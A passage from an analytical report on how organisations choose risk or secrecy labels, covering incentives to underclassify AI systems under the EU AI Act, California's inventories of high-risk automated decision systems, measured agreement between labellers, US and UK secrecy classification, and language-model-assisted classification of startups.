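With a 1 percent chance of a check, even a company that is certain its system is high-risk would save money by denying it. At 10 percent, companies would save money by using the high label even for many systems whose risk level is in doubt. More frequent checks could therefore correct the tendency to label systems too low, and eventually lead companies to label them too high.

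Whether underclassifying pays depends heavily on the actual cost of the duties. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system for certain high-risk systems. At that cost, with the same fine and 50 percent chance, underclassifying would pay only if regulators checked fewer than about 0.3 to 0.5 percent of systems. The estimate covers the added cost of compliance, but a company may lose more from a delayed launch than from paperwork.

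The fine is also a maximum. If the company expected to pay a tenth of it, underclassifying would save money whenever the chance of a check was below 27 percent. Smaller companies face lower maximums. Under the European Union's 2026 amending law, the limit for a "small mid-cap" company, one that has outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage. If that limit came to 300,000 euros for some company, the expected fine in the example would be at most 150,000 euros, and the company would save money by underclassifying even if regulators checked every system. Lawmakers set the lower limits to keep penalties proportionate, but the limits also weaken the incentive to classify systems honestly.

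The arithmetic leaves out some consequences of being caught. A regulator can still make the company meet the duties, and customers may go elsewhere. Many managers also obey the law without calculating whether compliance pays. The main high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how often regulators will check or how large the fines will be.

### The EU route, step by step

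The AI Act has two routes into the high-risk tier, one for AI in regulated products and one for listed uses. The second gives companies more chances to argue for a lower tier. Classification under this route depends first on the system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider (usually the company that developed it) specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

The provider compares that purpose with Annex III, a list in the Act. It covers eight areas:

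- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each of these areas has its own list of specific uses, and a system is high-risk by this route only if its purpose matches one of them. At this step, it doesn't matter whether a person makes the final decision. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that human involvement can't change the purpose a company built the system for.

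If the purpose does match, the provider can still claim one of four exemptions under Article 6(3). The examples below follow the Commission's draft.

| Exemption | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents, or marking them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
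| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A provider needs only one exemption and does not have to estimate separately how much harm the system could do. However, the Commission wants providers to read the exemptions narrowly and in light of their purpose, which is to exempt systems that don't materially influence decisions. A broad reading of "preparing" for a decision would cover almost any score, as long as a person signs the final form. The Commission therefore looks at what the system produces. A general reference to the law is much further from the decision than an evaluation of one applicant.

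A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A program that scores job applicants' suitability would normally be profiling, so its provider could not avoid the high-risk category by calling the score preparatory. The people profiled need not be the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a program that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions might have qualified for an exemption, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height without drawing conclusions about them isn't necessarily profiling.

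A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system or putting it into use. The document should describe the intended purpose, explain why the system falls under the list, identify the exemption, and say why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Neither the provider nor its customers then have to meet the main high-risk duties. Because customers also benefit from the lower-risk label, they may have little reason to question it, although the Commission encourages them to check the database before buying.

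The documentation and registration requirements, however, cover only systems that match a listed use and whose providers claim an exemption. A provider that describes its product as something outside the list has no exemption to document or register. A company that wants to avoid attention may therefore prefer to describe its product's purpose vaguely at the start than to claim an exemption later.

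### What the draft guidelines would close off

Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft of May 2026, a provider can't keep a product out of the high-risk tier just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. For example, a company that sells a "document assistant" to personnel offices couldn't rely on terms alone that forbid its use for hiring if a sales video shows it ranking CVs. A general-purpose product can also be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently limit or exclude the listed high-risk uses.

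This makes "intended purpose" easier to check than an official's motive for classifying a document, because regulators can find the purpose in instructions, contracts and advertisements. But the company writes these documents, and a careful company can keep them consistent while expecting customers to use the product differently. A customer who changes the purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can become responsible for the provider's duties. This is fair when the change is the customer's idea, but it could also let a seller who expected the change pass those duties on to the customer.

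A provider might try to avoid the rules by splitting one hiring system into several modules that each perform a narrow task. The European Commission's draft would treat the modules as one system if they together influence a decision about a person, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. Under the draft, requiring a person to approve the result isn't enough to earn the lower-risk label either.

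Changing a system's design to avoid a higher risk tier is not always gaming. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photograph on the passport chip is outside the high-risk category for remote biometric identification. It would fall into that category if it also searched for the face in a criminal database. A company that drops the search to avoid the category's duties has made the system less intrusive, which is one of the things risk tiers should encourage.

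Other boundaries track risk less closely. A camera system uses biometric data if it follows a person by their gait, but not if it follows them by their red scarf. The scarf system is less powerful because the person can take the scarf off, but it might do much the same job in a single railway station on a single afternoon. A company that switched methods there could avoid the biometric category without misdescribing anything or reducing the risk very much.

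A regulator that disagrees with a low label can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. But the Commission describes penalties for providers that misclassified a system "to circumvent" those rules, so the regulator would again have to prove intent. That would be hard if the provider had a plausible memo about preparatory tasks, much as it is hard when an official has a plausible reason for secrecy. In the earlier example, suppose a regulator that found a wrong label could prove intent one time in five. Even with the full 15-million-euro fine, underclassifying would then save the provider money on average if the chance of a check were below about 13 percent, instead of 2.7 percent.

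The consultation on the draft guidelines ended on 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned, and the Commission has promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

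### What the 2026 amending law changed

The amending law did not change the four exemptions or the profiling rule. The main argument was over the duty to register exempted systems. The Commission had proposed dropping it, but lawmakers restored it in their provisional deal, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The final law keeps the duty but removes two of the items that each entry had to contain. The provider must still write its full assessment, which national authorities can request.

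This was a sensible compromise for honest companies, and keeping the database matters more than the length of each entry. The database is the regulator's only list of companies that have excused themselves, and it lets the regulator pick entries at random or notice that one company has claimed the same exemption for twenty products. Shorter entries do give outsiders less information.

For AI built into products, the lawmakers paired their narrower definition of "safety component" with a safeguard. A system whose failure would endanger health or safety counts as a safety component even if the provider uses it only for something like convenience or efficiency. A test based on consequences is harder to game because a provider can choose how to describe a product's purpose but has much less control over what happens when the product fails.

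Providers can also use the transition rules to avoid high-risk duties. These duties generally do not cover a system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model if the design is unchanged. Providers thus have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to call later changes minor. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exception for existing systems spares companies from rebuilding products they sold in good faith, and AI companies that frequently update their software may not be able to use it for long.

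### California's count went from none to six

In California, agencies decide for themselves whether their systems count as high-risk. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to make a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". These are systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

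For its first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, published in January 2025, the California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies and received 198 answers. No agency reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Those that answered included the prisons department and the department that pays unemployment benefits.

Journalists already knew of state systems that seemed to qualify as high-risk. According to *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (CalMatters, 2025), the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would offend again and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. When a state lawmaker, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed in 2024 that agencies assess the risks of algorithms that make consequential decisions, legislative staff estimated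 the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. CalMatters noted that this estimate was hard to reconcile with the state's claim to have no such systems.

The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), was published in June and had a different result. The department surveyed 182 agencies, of which 175 responded and seven were excused. Four agencies reported six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial.

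| Agency | Systems in use |
|---|---|
| Corrections and Rehabilitation | Three tools for assessing prisoners and parolees |
| California State University | Proctorio, for supervising exams; Turnitin's detector of AI writing |
| Employment Development Department | A tool for detecting unemployment insurance fraud |

One of the prison tools, the California Static Risk Assessment, is a particularly clear case of a system that assists criminal justice decisions. It uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to predict whether they will be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and gives a score from 1 to 5. Prisoners who score 5 can't join the state's community reentry programmes and face stricter supervision on parole. The department can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

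The new list included systems the state had failed to report the year before, according to the headline of KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The earlier count of zero was wrong, so the increase to six does not mean the state bought six new systems in a year.

The department's checks could still miss high-risk systems. It interviewed agencies that reported a high-risk system to confirm that the label was right. Six other agencies, including the finance and transport departments, had also reported high-risk systems but withdrew them after deciding that they did not meet the definition, which left four of the original ten. The department describes no similar interviews with the roughly 165 agencies that reported none from the start, although it did let agencies add a system after the deadline.

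Interviewing an agency that answered yes can remove a needless label, but it can't find a system that another agency left out. A department that wanted to avoid questions would therefore do best to answer no. Answering yes also meant more paperwork, because the inventory covers each system's purpose, benefits, alternatives, safeguards and data. But these duties are light compared with those in the EU, and the two inventories don't prove that any agency deliberately gave a false answer. Some officials may have feared that a high-risk label would bring expensive duties later if a bill like Bauer-Kahan's passed, but that is a guess, and motive is as hard to prove here as it is in secrecy classification.

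### Innocent explanations

A low count can be correct. Many of the bodies California surveyed are small, such as the Acupuncture Board and the Colorado River Board, and may well have no software that makes important decisions about people. The six withdrawals may have been right too. One came from the California Science Center, which seems unlikely to use an algorithm that decides who gets housing or health care. In the EU, lawmakers deliberately listed only a limited set of uses, so most AI companies that choose a low label will be telling the truth.

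Unclear definitions also cause mistakes. California's definition covers decisions with significant effects, "including" those in six named areas. This could mean the areas are only examples, and agencies seem to have been unsure. The technology department notes that the six areas leave out tax systems. They leave out business licensing too, yet the cannabis department reported a tool, still in development, that analyses images of product packaging. It did so because the tool's decisions would affect licensed businesses. An official who read the list strictly could have left the tool out in good faith.

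The word "assist" also creates doubt. To check agencies' answers, the technology department asked whether a system gave a simple output for an immediate decision or a more complex one that fed into a wider review. An agency whose staff read a whole file and treat the score as one item in it might honestly think that people make the decision. The prisons department reported COMPAS, one of its three tools, even though it trains staff never to rely only on the score and lets them override it. Another agency with the same safeguards could have decided not to report the tool. Some officials may not know that a product they bought can score people, or whether anyone has turned that feature on. The EU's old definition of a safety component left providers with similar doubts.

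Confused labellers should make mistakes in both directions, while labellers who game the categories to avoid duties should mostly err toward the low tier, especially where nobody checks. All the known errors in California's first inventory were omissions, which fits avoidance. In the second, six agencies first chose a label they later judged too high, which fits confusion, unless some of them dropped the label because the interviews suggested it would cause them trouble.

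Randomly checking the agencies that said no would help distinguish the two. If one in ten of California's roughly 165 such agencies had an unreported system, a thorough inspection of 30 chosen at random would have more than a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors could start with purchasing records, which agencies keep for other reasons and have less reason to distort. They could then check whether the unreported systems were borderline cases or obvious ones like the prison score.

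Innocent mistakes also complicate the case for harsher penalties. If regulators heavily fined every wrong label, even innocent ones, companies would have good reason to call doubtful systems high-risk, and that tier would fill with trivial systems, much as the Secret category fills with trivial files. Requiring proof of intent for a large fine protects honest companies from this pressure. Regulators can still correct wrong labels without proving intent, and random checks would let them do so more often while reserving the largest fines for companies that clearly knew their labels were wrong.

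## How often do different people give the same case the same label?

A random check improves a label only if the inspector judges the case better than the person who labelled it. If a second inspector would have overruled the first, the check has just replaced one opinion with another. Disagreement also protects companies that game the categories, because they can argue that honest people would have disagreed about their product too. It therefore matters how often people who know the same facts choose the same tier. Few studies have measured this, and several figures that seem to measure it measure something else.

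### Why 80 percent agreement can be weak

Suppose two reviewers separately sort the same 100 AI systems, and each calls 20 of them high-risk.

| | Second reviewer: high | Second reviewer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer: low | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Two people labeling the same AI systems agreed on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them called high-risk. They agreed on 80 systems overall because both called another 70 low-risk.

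Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both reviewers had handed out their labels at random, they would both have said "high" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time and both said "low" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent. Kappa is the share of the remaining 32 points that the reviewers actually achieved:

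κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. A reviewer who called every system low-risk would also agree with either of these two reviewers on 80 systems. The agreement expected by chance would then also be 80 percent, so kappa would be zero.

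A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. If each reviewer had called 50 systems high-risk, and they had agreed on 40 high and 40 low, raw agreement would still be 80 percent but kappa would be 0.6. A low kappa for a rare tier may partly reflect the tier's rarity, so a good study publishes the whole table of how the reviewers' labels matched.

Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. A common approximation for its standard error is √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance), which gives 0.125 for these 100 systems. The 95 percent range is about 0.13 to 0.62, or from very poor to fairly good agreement. With 400 systems and the same proportions, it would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.50. Even with a large sample, kappa can't show whether the reviewers are right, because two reviewers who always made the same mistakes would score a perfect 1.

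### What secrecy inspections can show

Inspectors of classified documents judge whether the author chose the right mark. This is a weak test of agreement, because they see the author's mark before forming their own opinion and may hesitate to overrule it.

The 34 percent error rate from the Information Security Oversight Office's 2024 inspections is even weaker evidence, because it mainly reflects paperwork errors. Two people could have agreed on how secret all 55 or so documents were and still made those errors. Four of the five agencies also had few documents to inspect. One agency had reported creating hundreds, but most were email replies or forwarded messages.

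Errors in paperwork still make agreement harder to check. If an author cites "multiple sources" without listing them, an inspector can't compare the document's level with the levels of its sources, and so can't confirm the label even if it is right.

Faulty classification guides affect agreement more directly. The Information Security Oversight Office found faults in eight of the nine guides it examined, which came from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some faults were formal, such as a missing signature. But several guides omitted a level or left the decision to the reader, so two careful people could use the same guide and choose different levels.

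People also have to agree on what a mark means. When federal agencies reviewed old records for release, one used "D" for "deny automatic declassification" and "R" for "release", while another used "D" for "declassify" and "R" for "retain". Officials at the National Archives said the lack of a common standard caused some accidental releases of secrets.

### Two departments in 2006

That example comes from GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), a review of the Defense Department by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office published a companion review of the Energy Department on the same day, under the same main title. The two departments chose and trained their labellers very differently.

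| | Defense Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Who could classify derivatively | Potentially any of 1.8 million people with clearances | About 4,600 certified classifiers, each limited to their own field |
| Training | Yearly, but 8 of 19 units left out basic principles and 14 gave no test | A course before starting, and recertification every three years |
| Classification guides | At least 2,243, some of them out of date | More than 300, each approved by a central office |
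| Who checked the documents | GAO's analysts | The department's own inspectors |
| Documents checked | 111 | 12,170 |
| Result | Doubts about 29 (26%) | Errors in 20 (0.16%) |

At the Defense Department, GAO looked at what five offices close to the Secretary had classified over 21 months. Its most common doubt, raised 16 times, was whether all the classified information met the criteria. Ten times, similar information had different marks within a single document, which different customs between offices can't explain.

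GAO doubted the markings on 29 of the 111 documents, but that does not prove all 29 were marked wrongly. Three of the five offices replied, covering 17 of the 29. In 13 of those 17, GAO had questioned whether all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed that marking. The offices agreed that the information in five documents was unclassified and that a sixth document should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three and apparently defended the other four. The conceded errors affect about 5 percent of the 111 documents, but GAO got no answer about 12 of the documents it had doubted.

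GAO's own analysts also disagreed sometimes. Two of them separately reviewed each document with a 16-item checklist and agreed on more than 90 percent of the items. A third analyst settled the rest. GAO counted 213 marking errors, which would be about 12 percent of all the answers if each error corresponded to one item. Chance agreement would then be about 79 percent, and 90 percent agreement would mean a kappa of only about 0.53. This is a rough calculation, and the actual agreement was somewhat higher than 90 percent. But many of the items were clerical, such as whether a document named its sources, and people should agree about those more easily than about damage to national security.

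The share of documents that GAO doubted at Defense was about 160 times the Energy Department's error rate, and the share in which Defense conceded errors was about 33 times that rate. Several differences between the reviews make both ratios unreliable.

GAO lacked the expertise to judge nuclear secrets, so it relied on 34 inspections by the Energy Department's classification office instead of rechecking the documents itself. That office had also trained the classifiers and approved their guides. Inspectors and classifiers with the same training will tend to agree, even where an outsider would object.

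The inspectors also chose documents differently from site to site. At Los Alamos National Laboratory they could open any vault, and they found five errors in 449 documents. At a service centre in Albuquerque they chose from documents that local officials had picked out, and they found no errors in 840. This is a good reason to distrust a combined error rate, though it doesn't prove that officials hid their mistakes, because the two sites do different work.

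The two departments also classified different kinds of information. About three-quarters of the Energy Department's classification decisions in 2005 concerned nuclear information, which has its own law. Technical facts such as a weapon's yield are easier to list in a guide than the likely effect of a leak on diplomacy. A document with nuclear secrets also gets a single level, set by its most sensitive fact, whereas Defense officials had to mark each paragraph. The Energy Department's classifiers therefore had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

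Even classification specialists sometimes disagreed. Inspectors reported that a plant in Kansas City had misclassified two documents, but the plant appealed and the classification office agreed with it. Some of the 20 remaining errors were serious. One document in the Los Alamos technical library contained information about nuclear weapons but had no classification.

The Energy Department's system was still probably better. Officials from the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed it in 2005 and thought it was much better than the average agency's, singling out the training and the guides for praise. The department combined these with frequent inspections, so we can't tell from its record which helped most.

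Comparing two kinds of label within the Energy Department would be fairer. Besides classifying some papers, the department marked some unclassified ones "official use only", and it required no training or oversight for that marking. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, an earlier 2006 report, warned that this could lead to inconsistencies and errors. If inspectors had checked a random sample of both kinds, they could have compared labelling with and without required training under the same employer, though not on the same subjects.

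### AI systems that nobody could place

Most figures on classifying AI systems count unclear cases. *AI Act* (2023), by appliedAI, a German group that promotes the use of AI in industry, is now mainly of historical interest. It applied drafts of the EU law to 106 systems used in company departments such as purchasing and marketing. It put 19 in the high-risk tier, 44 in the low-risk tier and one in the prohibited tier, and found the other 42, or 40 percent, unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

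Many of the uncertainties came from undefined terms. For example, the group could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance counts as a "safety component" if it isn't part of the machine. One team's uncertainty about a case doesn't show that different teams would label it differently, and two teams might each find the same case clear but put it in opposite tiers. appliedAI raised the question of whether different people would agree, and invited the EU institutions to classify the unclear cases to find out.

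The group assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk tier to be safe. But the costs of the high-risk duties would give companies a reason to avoid that tier, and the study had no data on what they would do.

A related organisation, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, later applied the final law to 628 German startups. Its paper *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used public descriptions of 2,451 uses of AI and gave each startup the label of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 startups (11 percent). It labelled 142 of the other 559 as high-risk, or about a quarter.

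The two samples differed, and so did the causes of doubt, so we can't conclude from the drop from 40 to 11 percent that the law became clearer. Many of the 69 startups were hard to classify because their websites left out a decisive fact. One sold software for tracking people's movements in video, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify them. The company would know, so such a case is unclear only to outsiders. Other cases depended on how the customer would use the product. Software that monitors batteries might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, and its maker may not know where every buyer will install it.

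The institute compared its result with a 2021 European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the study counts a startup with one high-risk product and five harmless ones as high-risk, so the share of high-risk startups should be higher than the share of high-risk applications. The reviewers also ignored the exemptions for listed uses, such as narrow procedural tasks, because there was no official guidance on them yet. Some of the 142 startups might have qualified for an exemption. These choices matter because the institute used its findings to argue for delaying the high-risk duties.

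### Difficulty that people report

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) describes a web tool the researchers built to lead employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff through the final AI Act with a series of questions. They watched 11 people use it on real projects, improved it, and then had 67 others use it alone. Of the 67, 21 said particular questions had given them difficulty. Nine of those named the same question, which asked whether other EU product laws required an outside body to assess their product. To answer it, a user might need to know the details of some 20 laws.

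These figures can't show how often people disagree, because participants chose which systems to classify. Measuring agreement would have required at least two people to label the same system.

Reported difficulty can also be a poor guide to error. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules defined "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition could apply it confidently and get the wrong answer. Several people in the observed sessions misread the questions about banned practices because they thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. But a user who struggles with a question may well choose the right label after reading the explanation and asking a colleague.

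### Measured disagreement in Delft

In an experiment for *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hanif (2023) asked seven people with a legal background and nine with a mostly technical one to sort the same eight AI systems into the four tiers of the draft AI Act. Four of the systems were obvious cases and four were borderline. For some cases the participants had only the text of the draft, and for others they had a decision tree, a chain of up to 20 yes-or-no questions leading to a tier.

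Hanif measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two labellers. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Cases and labellers | Text only | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious, everyone | 0.320 | 0.440 |
| Obvious, legal background | 0.512 | 0.426 |
| Obvious, other background | 0.268 | 0.450 |
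| Borderline, everyone | 0.231 | 0.086 |
| Borderline, legal background | 0.200 | 0.121 |
| Borderline, other background | 0.157 | −0.032 |

Agreement was modest even on the cases Hanif chose for being obvious. On those cases, the tree raised agreement among people without legal training to about the level of the legal group. On the borderline cases, it lowered agreement in both groups, and the technical group agreed slightly less than chance would predict.

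One borderline case, a social robot that records the behaviour of autistic children to help with their treatment, shows how this happened. With only the text, most people called it high-risk. The tree began by asking whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights or the values of the European Union. People who answered yes tended to end up at "unacceptable risk", and those who answered no at "limited risk". A small difference of opinion about one vague question sent them to the tiers above and below high-risk.

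The problem may be this decision tree rather than decision trees in general. Hanif deliberately put the broad question about values first, while Schnitzer and colleagues' tool starts with whether the law applies and then goes through the law's lists. People should disagree less when a tree begins with factual questions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Hanif had also fixed the right answers to the obvious cases in advance. Accuracy on these cases rose from 65.6 percent without the tree to 71.9 percent with it, a difference of only two correct answers (21 versus 23 out of 32). With the tree, seven of eight people recognised the limited-risk case, up from four of eight, but only three of eight recognised the high-risk case, down from four. Most of the law's duties apply to high-risk systems, so a tool that improves overall accuracy but misses more of those systems could do more harm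 than good.

The experiment had only eight cases and 16 participants, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The law has changed since then, and the participants had no official guidelines to consult. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disagreement can be large than of how large it is today.

### Would guides, examples or specialists help?

A guide should improve agreement when it replaces a judgment with something the labeller can look up. The Energy Department's record fits this. For nuclear information, the department also forbade classifiers to copy classification levels from older documents. They had to find the item in a guide, so a mistake in one document couldn't spread to later ones.

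Officials with plenty of guides can still label the same case differently if their editions differ. GAO reported that the Defense Department units that could count their guides had over 2,200, but a central library that should have held copies had only about 1,400. The library's staff could not identify the missing guides and had no power to make anyone send an update, so two officials could easily have relied on different editions. The European Commission's guidelines for the AI Act at least come from a single source that anyone can read.

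People seem to want worked examples. In the unobserved part of the company study, users opened definitions and examples more than any other kind of help. Only 9 percent clicked to get an expert's contact details, although many rated having an expert available as very helpful. But popularity is weak evidence that examples help, because they can also mislead. A user whose product superficially resembles an example may copy its label without checking the feature that decided the case. The useful examples are probably pairs that differ in one decisive fact, like several in the Commission's draft.

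The German startups would be convenient for testing the guidelines. The institute finished classifying them before the Commission published its draft in May 2026. New reviewers could label the same startups from the same descriptions, with only half of the reviewers using the guidelines. If the guidelines work, kappa should be higher in that group. The test would be most informative for startups with complete descriptions, because guidelines can't supply facts that are missing from a website.

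Legal training seems to help with obvious cases but do little for borderline ones. With only the text, Hanif's legal group scored 0.512 on the obvious cases, nearly twice the other group's 0.268. On the borderline cases the scores were 0.200 and 0.157, a gap too slight to mean much in such a small experiment. This makes sense, because lawyers know the listed uses, but training can't settle a term that the law leaves open.

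Many classifications also depend on technical facts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe concluded that reliable classification requires both lawyers and technologists. For example, software that plans workers' shifts might be low-risk if it uses only the expected number of customers, but high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics. A lawyer could state that rule without knowing which data the software uses. The Energy Department solved a similar problem by certifying scientists and engineers to classify information in the subjects they already knew. That may be a better model for a large company than sending every product to a central legal team, provided someone checks the results.

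### Labelling by software

The simplest software only fills in the form. For classified email, the Information Security Oversight Office recommends marking tools with ready-made entries for each level and source. These tools should prevent many of the paperwork errors that inspectors find. Their effect on which level people choose is less certain, because everyone may accept the level a tool suggests. If that level is too high, people will agree more often but be less accurate.

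The appliedAI Institute for Europe had five language models from different companies read a description of each use and vote on its tier, with ties going to the lower tier. Two people then reviewed every label separately and discussed any that either of them rejected. The models' label matched the final one for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6 percent. The published table of results gives a chance agreement of about 35 percent and a kappa of about 0.84, far above any in the Delft experiment.

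But the two results aren't comparable. The reviewers saw the models' label and written justification before they decided, so they may have accepted some labels they would not have chosen themselves. The figure also leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could classify. The institute did not report how often its two reviewers agreed with each other, which would have shown how well we could expect a machine to do. The models are from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

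Nearly all the corrections lowered a startup's risk tier. The models labeled 197 startups high-risk, and the reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower tier. They moved none into the high-risk tier. Perhaps the models overstated the risk and missed no high-risk startups. Or perhaps the reviewers looked harder at high-risk labels, which have larger consequences, and missed some labels that were too low.

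The difference matters if a developer later trains software on the corrections. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 documents, of which 100 belong in the high tier. It labels 100 documents as high, but 20 of those labels are needless, and it misses 20 documents that belong in the tier. Reviewers who fear being blamed for a leak report the 20 misses and ignore the 20 needless labels, so the corrected record has 120 high labels. A program trained on that record will learn to put 12 percent of documents in the high tier instead of 10 percent. Further one-sided corrections can only add more high labels.

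This kind of overclassification would be hard to notice. Each new version of a classification program might match its reviewers' labels better than the last, so its measured accuracy would rise while its labels got worse. A program trained on officials' corrections would be at serious risk of overclassifying in this way, because officials rarely face consequences for needless secrecy.

A program trained mostly on corrections that lowered labels would learn to underclassify. California's technology department apparently interviewed only agencies that had reported high-risk systems, so training data drawn from its results would include many high labels that people had withdrawn and few low labels that they had raised.

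To avoid both problems, reviewers should label a random sample from every tier without seeing the program's answer. If two reviewers label each document, the kappa between them also gives a fair standard for the program. The main obstacle is effort. In the example, reviewers would find about ten needless labels by reading 50 documents from the high tier, but they would have to read about 450 from the low tier to find ten misses. An office short of time will be tempted to skip most of those 450, and its program will then learn mainly from the labels that reviewers lowered.

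## Does having fewer tiers help?

Using fewer tiers is another way to reduce disagreement, because two careful officials will usually differ only over cases near a boundary. The United Kingdom went from six tiers to three in 2014, which cut the number of boundaries from five to two. The United States has tried something similar with sensitive information that isn't secret, by replacing each agency's own markings with a single system. Neither government seems to have measured whether labels became more accurate, but both reforms show why the official number of tiers is a poor measure of how simple a scheme is.

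### What fewer boundaries can and can't do

Suppose the sensitivity of documents is spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, and two officials' readings of the same document differ by 5 points. Any one boundary then has about a 5 percent chance of falling between the readings. Suppose also that all tiers are equally wide and each tier's rules suit a document at its middle.

| | Six tiers | Three tiers |
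|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that the officials choose different tiers | 25% | 10% |
| Gap in protection when they do | 16.7 points | 33.3 points |
| Average gap over all documents | 4.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Average mismatch between a document and its tier's rules | 4.2 points | 8.3 points |

With three tiers, the officials disagree less than half as often, but each disagreement matters twice as much, so the average gap in protection falls by only a fifth. The rules also fit the typical document half as well. Counting only disagreements therefore makes the three-tier scheme look much better than it is.

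The main argument against cutting tiers is that information needing different levels of care ends up in the same tier. If a lunch menu and a witness's home address share a tier, people who handle the address will want to treat it more carefully, and they may start writing "sensitive" or "limited circulation" at the top of the page. These informal tiers have no written criteria, so an outsider who receives the page can't look up how to handle it.

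Having fewer tiers can also make gaming more tempting, because dropping a tier removes more duties. If a middle tier carries half the duties of the top one, a company that describes its product so that it falls one tier lower avoids only half the duties it would avoid by leaving the top tier of a two-tier scheme.

Real cases also cluster around certain boundaries, so the benefit of having fewer tiers depends on which boundaries are removed. Defense Department offices conceded six errors to GAO. Merging Secret and Confidential would have eliminated only one of them, because the other five concerned information that needed no label. The sample is tiny, but it fits older complaints about secrecy, which are mostly about harmless papers being labeled at all.

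### Britain's cut from six to three

The old British scheme had six markings: UNCLASSIFIED, PROTECT, RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. The 2014 reform reduced these to OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. According to Forces News, which covers the British armed forces, the reform aimed to make correct classification easier and to have every part of government work within a single framework.

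HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* bases each tier's protections on both the potential impact of a leak or loss and how much the information is likely to interest hostile parties. The US levels depend only on the expected damage. A British document can therefore stay in the lowest tier even if its publication would do harm, as long as no especially capable adversary is likely to go after it. SECRET is for very sensitive information that needs defending against determined and highly capable attackers.

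This makes OFFICIAL very broad. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's fact sheet on the reform, *Government Security Classifications*, places almost all personal information in OFFICIAL with no extra marking. In very limited circumstances, particular sensitivities might justify more controls, mostly procedural ones that restrict access to people who need to know. The fact sheet describes the policy as of December 2012, before the reform began, so officials already expected that some OFFICIAL information would need different treatment from the rest.

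The marking for such information is OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The government does not count it as a fourth tier, because the information is still OFFICIAL, but the marking means readers should take more care. The *NISR 2003 Classification Policy* from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the kinds of nuclear information that need protection and the level for each. It places some sensitive nuclear information under OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Under the same policy, staff aren't expected to mark routine OFFICIAL information.

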